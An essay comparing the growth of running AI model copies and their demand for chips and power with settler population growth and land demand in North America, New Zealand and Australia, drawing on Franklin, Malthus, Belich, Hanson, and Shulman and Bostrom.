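# Self-Replicating AI and Settler Population Growth Compared

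## Settlers, AI copies and what is being compared

Settler colonialism is a form of colonization in which newcomers stay, take the land, and replace or outnumber the people already living on it. Settler populations in North America, Australia and New Zealand grew through large families and immigration, and their demand for land grew with them because many new households lived by farming. An artificial intelligence (AI) model is software, so anyone who has it can copy it and run as many copies as the available hardware allows. Every running copy needs chips, electricity and a building to house the hardware. If AI systems can multiply as fast as hardware allows, will their demand for resources grow as settlers' demand for land did, only faster?

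Comparing self-replicating AI with settler population growth first means asking how fast the numbers can rise and how much each additional copy takes up. The word "copy" makes the question seem somewhat simpler than it is.

### What copying an AI model involves

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to input. Copying them is an ordinary file transfer. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second network link can move in about thirteen minutes at almost no cost. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) treat the ease and speed of exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, but add the condition "provided computer hardware is available".

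The condition matters because a file on a disk does nothing by itself. To run a model, which engineers call inference, an operator loads its weights into the memory of specialised chips. The chips then run calculations with those weights for every small piece of text the model produces, and they draw power the whole time. One running session is one copy, or instance. A server can run many sessions at once from a single loaded set of weights, but each session also needs some memory of its own for the material it is working on, which limits how many the server can hold. A copy therefore usually takes up a share of a server's compute (its chips, memory and running time) until its session ends.

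So a company might run a million copies from one stored file, or keep a thousand stored files and run none. Apart from a little disk space, only the running copies add to demand. Since sessions start and stop all day, the number running at once is the equivalent of a population. Counting every copy ever started would be like counting every birth and leaving out the deaths. Turnover can be very quick. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator could delete one digital mind and immediately replace it with a complete copy of the newest edition on the same hardware.

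Training a new model means running many chips, often for weeks or months, to produce a new set of weights, while copying only adds instances of an existing model. The same machines can do both. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies building such models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train a powerful model could afterwards run millions of instances of it, a figure he matches to the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. On his account, the number of instances could jump suddenly when a training run ends, with no new hardware.

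He also expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a count of instances is less definite than a census of people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, has a leading company running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. If the hardware a copy needs rises in proportion to its speed, the same machines could run fifty million copies at human speed. Shulman and Bostrom think the relation would be close to proportional at first. The operator therefore partly chooses the number of copies, and the quantity of chips and power used to run them is a steadier measure.

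### Demand and doubling

The basic formula is the same for farms and for servers:

total demand = numbers × use per head

As an illustration in round numbers, 10,000 settler households with 100 acres each would occupy a million acres. A million AI copies, if each used one kilowatt's worth of servers and cooling, would draw one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the whole computing fleet of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Each hypothetical copy would use slightly less electricity than one of those homes.

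Numbers and use per head can change in opposite directions. If numbers double while use per head halves, total demand stays the same. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, so its power draw rose between nine and ten times in two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the fleet's computing power rose about seventeen times over the same period. On these rounded figures, the electricity used per unit of computing fell by something like 40%, but total electricity use still rose steeply.

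The other formula describes growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous yearly rate r, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

and the doubling time, the t at which e^(rt) equals 2, is 0.69 divided by r. A population that doubles every 25 years is therefore growing at 0.69 / 25, or about 2.8% a year. In a century it doubles four times and ends up sixteen times as large. A population that doubles every year grows by 100% a year. (The continuous rate is 69%; growth on top of growth within the year makes up the rest.) After ten years it is about a thousand times as large, and after 25 years, when the slower population has doubled once, it has multiplied more than 33 million times.

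No supply on Earth could grow exponentially for long, so an exponential rate describes only a limited period, and it is useful to ask what ends it. OpenAI's fleet roughly tripled in power each year, doubling every seven or eight months. But one company can grow for a while by buying a larger share of the chips the world already makes, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Continuous growth rates also add, so if the number of copies rises at 50% a year and the power each copy uses falls at 20% a year, total demand for power rises at 30% a year. Predicting resource use therefore requires both rates, not just a forecast of the number of copies.

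### What stands for what

The comparison needs a counterpart on the AI side for each part of the settler process, and each pairing rests on an assumption.

| Settler society | AI systems | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Starting new copies from stored weights | Someone keeps wanting more copies, and keeps paying for the hardware they occupy |
| Immigration | Moving a model onto data centres that already exist | The owners of those data centres rent out or give up capacity, and their chips can run the model |
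| Land | Chips, electricity and sites | Demand outruns supply, even though factories can make more chips and nobody could make much more land |
| Cost of starting a farm | Cost of a server and the power to run it | A copy earns more than it costs to run, or somebody will carry the loss |

Starting an AI copy is less like a settler birth than it first appears. Settler numbers compounded because children grew up and had children of their own. An AI copy can work as soon as it starts, but it doesn't automatically produce more copies. A company or its customer usually decides how many to run, and even when an AI agent starts more copies to help with a task, somebody pays for each one. There can therefore be many copies without compounding. For their number to compound, their work has to earn the money that buys more hardware or go into making that hardware.

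There is more evidence for the second row. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had between 12 and 16 million "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick) in service at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to go into service after delivery. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for around 20% to 30% of that. A model could in principle spread onto much of the rest as fast as its files could be transferred. But this would add no chips, so unless the machines were idle, whatever ran on them before would have to shrink or stop, and this kind of growth would end once the existing stock was full.

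The biggest difference between the two processes is land. Settlers got more of it mostly by taking it from the people who lived there. AI copies run on chips made in factories, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that manufacturers could produce hardware quickly as long as its output covers the cost of making it. But AI copies also need inputs that other people already use. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, about software versions of human minds, lists raw materials, energy and "real estate" as the ingredients of a growing digital population, and imagines that population eventually having to leave the solar system to get enough of them. Data centres and towns can compete for the same electricity long before that point.

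AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A server commonly holds several such chips, so it is a serious investment, though one that many copies share. An operator who cannot pay for the machine cannot benefit from cheap copying, just as a settler family without money for tools, stock and seed could not start a farm on open land.

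### Who has compared them

The oldest relevant comparison, in Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), is with having children. Hanson considered "uploads", computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to behave as the originals would. An upload thinking of copying itself, he wrote, is "much like a parent considering making a child". It would weigh the cost of the copy, the life that copy could afford, and how much it would value having another being like itself. Hanson argued that copies, unlike children, need no upbringing or training, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories produced new brains and bodies, if someone paid the factories. His uploads have human desires and decide for themselves whether to copy, which is only partly true of today's AI models.

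Shulman and Bostrom extended the idea to digital minds in general. They argue that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime, with numbers growing exponentially or faster "until limited by other constraints".

Comparisons with immigrants are more recent and more political. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, compares AI point by point with what she calls the conservative nightmare of immigration, in which newcomers with unfamiliar values provide very cheap labour, undercut local wages, gradually gain influence and end up in control. She adds that the scale of the influx will be "breathtaking". Her essay *Why is the advent of AI a big deal, and more worrying than previous advents?* gives the demographic reason. Until now, human procreation was the only way to make new agents that mattered, so the world's total could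 not change very fast, although migration could quickly change the number in one place. She describes AI agents as able to arrive at the pace of a migration without reducing the population anywhere else.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same image at Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he spoke of millions of AI immigrants travelling at the speed of light. He also told the story of King Vortigern, who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to Britain to fight his enemies and found that they meant to stay. The mercenaries were real settlers who took the country, but Harari's point was about control and loyalty. He did not argue from birth rates or the demand for land.

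Others have described AI as a population without calling it a migration. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei pictures powerful AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and rapidly growing set of skilled humans on another planet who can act on Earth only through the internet. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay written partly with AI in mind, discusses what the Aztecs, the Māori and Aboriginal Australians could have done as the weaker side. Its lessons are about alliances, coordination and adopting the stronger side's technology, with little on how fast the newcomers multiplied.

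The phrase "AI colonialism" usually refers to technology companies acting as colonisers, and the number of running AI copies hardly matters to that criticism. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* (2026), Nick Couldry, co-author of a book on data and colonialism, likens these companies' attitude to data to the colonial habit of "just taking everything". *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias, 2026) is also about data extraction and corporate power. The literature does touch on resources in one place, where *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) includes the burden on the planet's natural resources among the reasons for objecting.

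Ross Douthat (2026), in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe*, compares AI to the newly found continent rather than to the settlers, and the rest of us to Europeans trying to judge explorers' reports. Hanson now rejects the image of AIs as rival newcomers. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that AIs inherit human culture and so count as humanity's descendants. Descendants also need room, so his objection doesn't change the calculation of demand, though anyone who accepts it will feel differently about who needs the room.

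Each of these writers uses part of the comparison. The full version, which compares births to copies and farmland to chips and power, seems rare in print.

### Three positions

People who have thought about copying and resources tend to hold one of three views. The first is that copying makes demand for resources grow explosively, perhaps by 30% a year or more, because copies can earn the money to buy hardware for more copies and eventually build it themselves. The second is that compute and energy limit growth, so the number of copies can rise only as fast as chip factories, power plants and data centres are built, however easy copying is. The third is that owners and goals matter more than numbers, because whoever controls the copies decides how many to run, how much each may use and what they are for.

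## How settler population growth became demand for land

In a 1751 essay, Benjamin Franklin argued that the population of Britain's American colonies was growing so much faster than Europe's because cheap land let colonists marry young and have large families, who then wanted more land. This loop is the closest parallel in settler history to AI copies that earn the money for more copies. It explains a good deal of North American population growth in Franklin's lifetime, but much less of the later growth in Australia and New Zealand.

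### Franklin's argument

Franklin starts *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc* from the claim that people marry more often and earlier where they can easily support a family. In most of Europe, farmers already occupied all the land, so young people without any had to work for those who had it. Competition for work kept their wages low, and they married late or not at all. In the colonies, a labourer who understood farming could soon save enough to buy new land. He could see that his children would be able to do the same, so he wasn't afraid to have a large family.

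Franklin then put rough numbers on this. If Europe had one marriage a year for every hundred people, America might have two. If a European marriage produced four births, an American one might produce eight. If half of those eight children grew up and married at about 20, each couple would leave four adults in the next generation. He concluded that the number of colonists must double at least every 20 years.

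That last step is a little hasty, because a couple who marry at 20 have their eight children over the next fifteen or twenty years, so the average gap between parent and child is nearer 28 years than 20. With four surviving children per couple, the population would double about every 28 years, and with five, about every 21. Later in the essay, Franklin used a safer figure of 25 years.

The loop also kept wages high, because hired men left to start their own farms. Labour in Pennsylvania was no cheaper than it had been thirty years earlier, although thousands of labourers had arrived. High wages helped other labourers save for farms. Franklin expected this to go on for "many Ages" because the continent was so large.

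Benjamin Franklin wrote that only crowding and competition for the means of living limit the growth of plants and animals, and that one nation could fill an empty Earth in a few ages. He thought that about 80,000 English immigrants had already become more than a million people, and that if this population doubled every 25 years, America would have more English people than England within a century. If they lived in households of seven with 100 acres each, a million people would need about 14 million acres, and their sixteen million descendants a century later would need nearly 230 million.

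Franklin worked this out because he wanted Britain to secure as much land as it could in its negotiations with France over where their American territories met. According to the National Humanities Center's *Two Americans on Trade and the Colonies’ Value to Great Britain*, he argued that the colonies' territory had to grow exponentially along with their population. The essay was political advocacy, though much of its demography turned out to be right.

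Franklin also knew that people already lived on the land he wanted. He wrote that Europeans had found America "as fully settled as it well could be by Hunters". Hunters need far more land per person than farmers do, and he claimed that Native Americans had therefore been willing to part with some of theirs. He did not mention that many peoples of eastern North America farmed, with maize as a main crop. Elsewhere in the essay, his list of rulers and inventors who deserve to be called fathers of their nations includes any prince who "removes the Natives to give his own People Room".

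Benjamin Franklin understood that driving people off their land reduced their numbers. He listed conquest and loss of territory among the things that shrink a nation, and gave the example of the Britons, whom the Saxons drove into Wales. The Britons' numbers fell until the poor country could feed them, while the Saxons multiplied on the land the Britons had left.

The closing paragraphs are openly racial and show that Franklin wanted room only for some people's descendants. He complained that German immigrants were turning Pennsylvania into a "Colony of Aliens", wished there were more white people in the world, and asked why America should bring in more Africans when it could exclude them. The first printings left out these paragraphs, as Impicciatore recounts in *Causes and consequences of population growth*, but Franklin's political enemies later reprinted them during an election.

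The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus drew a gloomier conclusion from Franklin's figures. In the 1803 edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population*, he cited the northern American states as an example of how a population grows when little holds it back. He said their population had doubled in less than 25 years for a century and a half. He thought that food supplies could grow only by a steady amount, so a population that kept doubling would always reach their limit. Impicciatore attributes the two men's difference partly to where they lived, since land was plentiful around Franklin and scarce around Malthus. He also notes that Franklin did not discuss the long run. A population of one million that doubled every 25 years would exceed four billion after three centuries.

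Malthus thought cheap land only partly explained why the English colonies grew so fast. In a passage that Haines (2000) quotes in *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*, he pointed out that the Spanish and Portuguese colonies also had plenty of good land. He thought the English colonies grew faster because they also had more liberty and equality, hardly any taxes, and laws that made it easy to sell and divide property.

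### Births and immigrants in the United States

Franklin's forecast held up well. Impicciatore reviews evidence that colonial women married between 19 and 22, compared with 25 or 26 in England, and that the colonial population doubled roughly every 25 years after 1670. The 1850 United States census counted 19.6 million white people, and the British census a year later counted 17.9 million people in England and Wales. Franklin was right partly by luck, because not all those white Americans had English ancestors and he had probably underestimated how many immigrants had come.

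The usual measure of family size is the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would bear at the birth rates of a given year. The demographic historian Michael Haines gives a rate for white American women of 7.04 in 1800, 5.21 in 1860 and 3.56 in 1900. Family size therefore halved over a century in which the country kept gaining farmland. Black women had more children than white women in the 1850s, about 7.9 each, but most of them were enslaved, so their growing families could not acquire farms of their own.

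Most of the growth still came from births. The table draws on Haines's *Components of population growth, by decade*. The first three columns of figures in the table give yearly rates per 1,000 people.

| Decade | Total growth | Births minus deaths | Net migration | Migration's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 30.1 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 1820s | 28.9 | 26.8 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1850s | 30.4 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 32% |
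| 1880s | 22.7 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 31% |
| 1900s | 19.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 35% |

The population grew about 3% a year in both the 1790s and the 1850s, fast enough to double in 23 years. But births minus deaths contributed over a fifth less in the 1850s, and immigrants made up the difference. The last column somewhat understates immigration's contribution, because immigrants' children count as births. Haines (1994), in an earlier version of *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*, puts recorded arrivals between 1790 and 1920 at more than 33 million, and many of them had families in America.

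### Did cheap land really mean larger families?

If Franklin was right, birth rates should have been highest where land was easiest to get and fallen as each district filled up. The broad pattern fits this prediction. George Tucker, a professor at the University of Virginia, noticed in the 1850s that the more crowded American states had fewer young children per woman. A century later, Yasuba compared states and found the same relation between fertility and available land, and Forster, Tucker and Bridge found it by comparing counties. A review of Yasuba's book, *Birth Rates of the White Population in the United States 1800 1860*, pointed out that his data were poor.

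Easterlin looked at individual farm households in the northern states in 1860 and found that families were largest just behind the frontier. On the frontier itself, the work was clearing trees, which needed adults, and many households consisted of a single man.

Land could affect births in several ways. Young couples usually set up their own households, so they married later when farms were expensive. Farmers also hoped to settle their children on land nearby, partly because those children would support them in old age. When land was expensive, they could provide for fewer children. Children were also useful workers where hired hands were scarce.

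Haines, Hacker and Jaremski (2020), in *Early Fertility Decline in the United States*, ran the largest test, using census records of about 12 million married white couples between 1830 and 1880 to compare the number of children under five in each household. Couples in counties where farmland prices were one standard deviation above average had only 1% to 3% fewer young children than couples in counties where prices were one standard deviation below. Differences by occupation were larger. Professional couples had 16% fewer young children than farming couples in 1850 and 23% fewer in 1880. Differences by birthplace could be larger still, as German-born couples in 1880 had 35% more young children than American-born couples.

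The results for wealth didn't fit the theory very well either. The richest couples had fewer children than couples of middling wealth, but they should have had the most if parents limited their families because they couldn't buy farms for all their children. Haines and colleagues call the support for the land explanation inconsistent and make no claim about cause.

But their test probably misses much of Franklin's mechanism. It covers couples who had already married, whereas Franklin thought cheap land worked by letting people marry sooner. Hacker, one of the three, had argued earlier that later and rarer marriage accounted for most of the fall in the ratio of children to women before 1860. The statistical model also compares couples within the same state, so it leaves out large differences between states, such as the gap between long-settled Massachusetts and newly settled Illinois. Cheap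 land therefore probably did add to the population growth that increased demand for land, mainly through marriage, and by much less once other influences on family size took hold.

### New Zealand and Victoria

No population grows at much more than 3% a year from births alone. Two British colonies grew far faster, and their land changed hands in quite different ways.

When the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, New Zealand had about 2,000 European residents and perhaps 80,000 Māori. The censuses of the late 1850s recorded roughly 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. By 1881 there were about 490,000 settlers and some 45,000 Māori. In the 23 years to 1881, the settler population doubled about every seven and a half years. If it had grown 3% a year, it would have doubled only once, to just under 120,000.

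The rest were immigrants or their children. Gold drew many of them to the South Island in the 1860s. From 1870 the colonial government borrowed heavily in London to build railways and pay migrants' fares. Bennett, in *boom and bust 1870s*, says that New Zealand's booms brought debt, immigrants, and more marriages and children, so immigration and births often rose together.

Settlers acquired land on a large scale before they were a majority. In 1848 the Crown bought a huge tract of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for £2,000, when Māori still far outnumbered settlers in New Zealand as a whole. Māori resistance to land sales was stronger in the North Island, where war broke out in 1860. The government then confiscated about three million acres, though it later returned part of this land. From 1865 a special court converted land that Māori communities held by custom into individual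 titles, which the holders could sell. By then there were enough settlers to occupy the land they gained.

In Victoria, in south-eastern Australia, the demand for land came before most of the settlers did. Sheep owners crossed from Tasmania in the mid-1830s and spread over the grasslands within about fifteen years. By 1851 the colony had around 77,000 settlers and some six million sheep. A grazier might occupy tens of thousands of acres with a handful of shepherds, so land use per person was very high. The Aboriginal population fell from at least 10,000 when the graziers arrived to roughly 2,000, through disease, killing and the loss of its food supply.

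Then, in 1851, prospectors found gold. The census of 1861 counted about 540,000 people, seven times as many as ten years before. Births alone would have brought the 1851 population to around 100,000. But the newcomers, many of them young men, needed little land while they dug for gold, so the area in use grew far less than sevenfold. When the easy gold ran out, former miners campaigned for the government to open the graziers' land to small farmers. Predictions of Victoria's demand for land based on its population would have been badly wrong in both decades.

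### Booms, busts and exports

The historian James Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth*, treats growth of this kind as the rule for English-speaking settlement in the nineteenth century. He counts 12 million English-speakers in the world in 1780 and 200 million in 1930, a nearly seventeenfold increase, which means the number doubled about every 37 years. This is slower than the 25-year doubling of Franklin's colonists, partly because Belich's total includes people who stayed in Britain. The total also includes immigrants from elsewhere who took up English, so it doesn't measure births alone.

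An average over 150 years also hides the bursts of growth that most interest Belich. In a chapter quoted in Strong Towns' *Recommended Reading*, he describes a cycle that begins with a boom of five to fifteen years, in which the population of a large frontier area at least doubles within a decade. Doubling in a decade requires growth of about 7% a year. The highest rate of natural increase in the American figures above is 2.7%, so more than half of the growth must come from people moving in.

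During the boom, the frontier imports more than it exports. Settlers make their living by selling food, tools, animals, houses and town lots to the people who arrive after them. Australian Book Review gives the example of shovel sellers, who get rich along with the bankers and surveyors as the shovels pour in. This trade doesn't need customers overseas, but it does need more settlers to arrive the next year with their own or borrowed money. *Cyclonic Booms, Inevitable Busts, Staples to the Rescue*, from the Progressive Economics Forum, quotes Belich on the "pyramid-selling character" of booms.

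A boom collapsed when lenders lost confidence or newcomers stopped arriving. Belich estimates that a bust ruined about half of the farms and businesses founded during the boom. In the next stage, which he calls "export rescue", those who remained looked for something to sell abroad, such as wheat, wool, timber or, later, refrigerated meat. The economy recovered around that export, but more slowly than it had grown during the boom.

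Melbourne, the capital of Victoria, is one of Belich's main examples. At the peak in 1888, more than 80% of private investment in Victoria was going into Melbourne buildings, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Replenishing the Earth, by James Belich* (2009). Builders put up houses with nobody to live in them. For a few years, expected population growth was enough to create demand for land and buildings.

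Cheaper transport made the bursts possible, and much of it predated steam. MacRaild (2009), in *Book of the week*, stresses Belich's evidence on wind, water and draught animals. Atlantic traffic could change quickly. For example, North America's share of Britain's timber imports rose from 6% at the start of the nineteenth century to 74% between 1819 and 1823. Emigration had once carried a stigma, but newspapers, shipping agents and letters home made it respectable, and relatives overseas sent money for fares.

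### What drove the demand?

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to population growth. In the simplest account, which is close to Franklin's, families outgrow their farms, so the younger children move on. Richards (2010), in a mostly admiring review of Belich, makes a similar case for Britain. Mass emigration began after 1815, during what he calls the fastest phase of population growth in modern European history, and he finds it impossible to believe that the two were unconnected. He thinks the explanation probably lies in the villages the emigrants left, which historians understand less well than the ships and the colonies.

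Belich plays down land hunger and gives more weight to changing attitudes to emigration. The timing supports him, because population pressure builds slowly and settlement came in spurts. Crowded English villages can help explain why so many people were ready to leave when offered a passage and the promise of a farm, but not why Melbourne boomed in 1888 and slumped a few years later. Population pressure may have supplied the migrants, while credit and promotion largely determined when and where they went.

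Historians also disagree about the role of exports. An older school of economic historians held that settlers went where they could produce goods to export, such as wool or cotton. Belich replies that exports usually grew after the boom, and that growth during the boom drove further growth. Richards thinks this comes close to circular reasoning. He says new colonies had to build ports and roads before they could export anything, so a few years of heavy imports don't prove that settlers had no export in mind. In Argentina, which Belich also discusses, Francis finds that export prices rose strongly relative to import prices in the nineteenth century, and that frontiers could expand where land was abundant. Belich's account is less circular if the money came from outside, as a lot of it did, because growth could then drive more growth for as long as investors in London kept lending.

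Other historians study the rules of land ownership. John Weaver's *The Great Land Rush and the Making of the Modern World* (2003) follows the surveyors, speculators and lenders who turned territory into property that people could buy, sell and borrow against. Someone who expects land to rise in price will want as much of it as he can pay for, however many children he has. Speculative demand is therefore not subject to the rough limit that household farming puts on land use per person.

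Stuart Banner's *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) shows that much of the land in what became the United States passed by purchase and treaty, but that the sales became less and less voluntary as the settlers' side gained power and increasingly wrote the rules. In the Pacific colonies Banner later compared, British officials treated Māori as owners whose land the Crown had to buy, but treated Australia as though nobody owned it. Settlers from the same country, with much the same birth rates, took land under both systems, so population growth can't explain the difference in rules.

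In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers wanted land, whereas other colonisers mostly wanted people's labour. A settler society therefore works to eliminate the existing owners by killing, removing or assimilating them. He called invasion "a structure not an event" because this effort continues through law and policy long after the first fighting. If Wolfe is right, a settler state would have wanted the land even if its families had been half the size. Of the historical accounts, his is the closest to the view that demand for AI hardware will depend on the aims of whoever owns the systems.

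Small numbers of graziers took most of Victoria's grassland, which supports Weaver and Wolfe. The American farm frontier is harder for them to explain, because a state that claimed territory on a map needed settlers to hold it, and the high birth rates Franklin described supplied them.

### Squatters

Settlers often moved onto land before any government allowed it. In North America and Australia, people who occupied land without legal title were called squatters, and officials spent decades trying to restrain them.

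After defeating France, Britain issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains. British ministers wanted to avoid expensive wars with Native nations, several of which had just attacked British forts. Colonists crossed the mountains anyway. Soldiers evicted some of them and burned their cabins, but many came back. In 1768 British officials negotiated treaties that moved the boundary west, although some of the Native nations that used the land had not agreed to sell it.

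The United States inherited the problem of squatters, and in the 1780s federal troops drove them off land north of the Ohio River, again without lasting success. Squatters could vote, and politicians in the new western states took up their cause. In 1841 Congress rewarded squatting by passing the Preemption Act, which let a squatter on surveyed public land buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price before it went to auction.

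Melbourne began as a squatters' camp. In 1835 John Batman, a Tasmanian grazier, claimed to have bought a vast area from Aboriginal elders by treaty. The governor of New South Wales declared the agreement void and said the newcomers were trespassing on Crown land. More settlers arrived with sheep, and within about a year the government had opened the district to settlement. It then sold graziers yearly licences to use the land, which it still claimed to own.

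These episodes suggest that states did not direct the whole process. Governments sometimes wanted slower expansion, usually because it was cheaper, but lacked the soldiers or political will to enforce it. But squatters couldn't have kept much of their land for long without the state. They needed troops when the people they had displaced fought back, and courts to turn occupation into a title that a bank would accept.

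### Indigenous population loss

Franklin's loop required cheap land, and more of it became available as its owners' populations shrank. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases that Indigenous peoples in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand had never been exposed to. An epidemic could strike nearly everyone in a village at once and leave nobody well enough to fetch water or bring in the harvest. The English colonists who founded Plymouth in 1620 built on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village that an epidemic had emptied a few years earlier, so they had cleared fields before their own population had grown.

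Disease did more damage where people were also losing wars and land. Armies burned crops and food stores, and people who had fled or been forced from their homes were hungrier and more crowded when the next outbreak came. In the late 1830s the United States forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 of them died. *Demography and Demographic Trends* attributes the decline in the Indigenous population, which lasted into the early twentieth century, to new diseases, warfare, loss of territory and changes in the way of life.

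The same work estimates that the Native American population of the region fell from about 1.15 million in 1650 to 780,000 in 1750 and 370,000 in 1850. Over the same years, the colonial and later United States population, which includes enslaved Africans and their descendants, rose from 75,000 to 1.17 million and then 23.2 million. Native people outnumbered the newcomers fifteen to one in 1650, but by 1850 the newcomers outnumbered them by more than sixty to one. The two populations were about equal in the 1730s or 1740s.

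Most of that reversal came from settler population growth. If the Native population had stayed at its 1650 level, the newcomers would still have matched it by about 1750. But many epidemics had struck before 1650, and estimates of the population north of Mexico before Europeans arrived range from around two million to several times that. If five million Native people had still lived there, the newcomers would not have matched them until about 1800, even at their actual growth rate. The newcomers would almost certainly have grown more slowly, since five million people would have been using and defending the land that made early marriage possible.

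## The case that copying makes resource demand explosive

The uploads in Hanson's 1994 essay don't have to grow up, so they can start work as soon as someone pays for their hardware. His argument is about wages as much as speed, and it explains why copying might continue long after the first easy profits are gone.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much care whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have her skills but not her job, her spouse or her belongings. She might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even buy its own hardware with a loan, repay it and still be glad to exist.

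Now there are two lawyers, and each faces the same choice again. They keep copying until competition for work has lowered the wage of contract lawyers to the lowest income at which they would still make a copy. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, wages would fall almost as fast, because the willing ones could fill the market by themselves, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages up. At the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, many of the lawyers who were working before the copying began have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

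In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he later said that copying stops when the wage just covers the rent and running cost of the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two rivals to compete for the same kind of job. The training share can become tiny. If training a lawyer costs $1 million (an invented figure) and a million copies split it, each has to earn back one dollar. The wage is then close to the cost of hardware and electricity, which is the subsistence cost of a copy. That cost can fall too, because a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware time per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen.

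All this assumes that the copiers compete. Hanson noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, to keep the price of their work up, much as a software company sets the price of a licence. A company with the only good model could do the same, though this would be harder once rivals had models nearly as good. Hanson also expected a slow start in many trades, because workers learn most of a job from the people around them.

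Hanson argues that copying could push wages toward bare subsistence, even though few people today would work for so little. Copying would stop well before then if every capable upload thought the pay too low to justify another copy, but uploads willing to copy themselves for less would make up a growing share of those deciding. Among humans this kind of selection is slow. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a minority could in principle outgrow everyone else, but only over many generations, and economies change much faster than that.

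Uploads could go through many rounds of copying in a few years, and a copy inherits its original's values far more exactly than a child inherits its parents'. Lenders would speed up the process by looking for capable uploads with modest needs, since these would be the most likely to repay their loans. Before long, most uploads would be copies of the few who were willing to work for the lowest pay.

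Hanson thinks that uploads who copied themselves simply because they liked having copies would gain numbers for a while and then fall behind in both wealth and population. Over many rounds, selection should favour whatever brings the highest long-term return, including spending on new skills or on enough leisure to work well. The population would therefore tend towards the point where one more copy is no longer worth its cost, and would grow further only as technology made more copies worthwhile.

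Selection could act on today's AI models, even if the models don't want anything, if the companies that run them start more copies of the models that earn the most per dollar of hardware and switch off the others.

### Copies that pay for copies

Shulman and Bostrom's argument also doesn't depend on what the copies want. If manufacturers keep building hardware as long as it is profitable, wages fall until natural resources become scarce and a digital mind earns only what it costs to run. That wage might not be enough to keep a human alive, or even to run an obsolete digital mind that needs more hardware to do the same work. Public financial support wouldn't solve this, because a population that grows whenever it can afford to would use up any amount of it.

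Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hardware for one copy costs $20,000, customers pay $10 for an hour of its work, and running it costs $1 an hour. Working round the clock, the copy makes a profit of $9 an hour, enough to buy hardware for a second copy after about 2,200 hours, or 13 weeks. If every copy does the same, the number of copies doubles every 13 weeks and grows about fifteenfold in a year. An owner of a thousand copies could expand faster by pooling their profits and buying a new machine every two or three hours at first, which would cut the doubling time to about nine weeks.

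The price of an hour's work is unlikely to stay at $10 as the number of copies grows. Suppose instead that each doubling in the number of copies lowers the price by a fifth, and that the hardware wears out after four years.

| Copies running | Price of an hour's work | Left after running costs | Time to pay for another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $9.00 | 13 weeks |
| 4,000 | $6.40 | $5.40 | 22 weeks |
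| 16,000 | $4.10 | $3.10 | 38 weeks |
| 64,000 | $2.62 | $1.62 | 73 weeks |
| 256,000 | $1.68 | $0.68 | 176 weeks |

The number of copies now grows about eightfold in the first year. Each further doubling takes longer, and copying stops at around 315,000 copies, when an hour's work sells for $1.57. That is the subsistence cost in this example, made up of $1 for running the copy and 57 cents towards replacing its hardware. Demand for hardware and electricity has still multiplied by 315, since the last copy uses as much of both as the first, although its owner barely breaks even. If the price of the hardware then halves, the limit rises to almost 590,000 copies and growth starts again.

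The population growth Franklin described also depended on what a new household could earn, but colonial wages stayed high because labourers kept leaving to start farms. Copies of an AI lawyer can't leave the market for legal work in this way, so each new copy lowers the pay of the rest. Cheaper hardware or new kinds of work would have to keep copying profitable, as new land kept colonial wages high.

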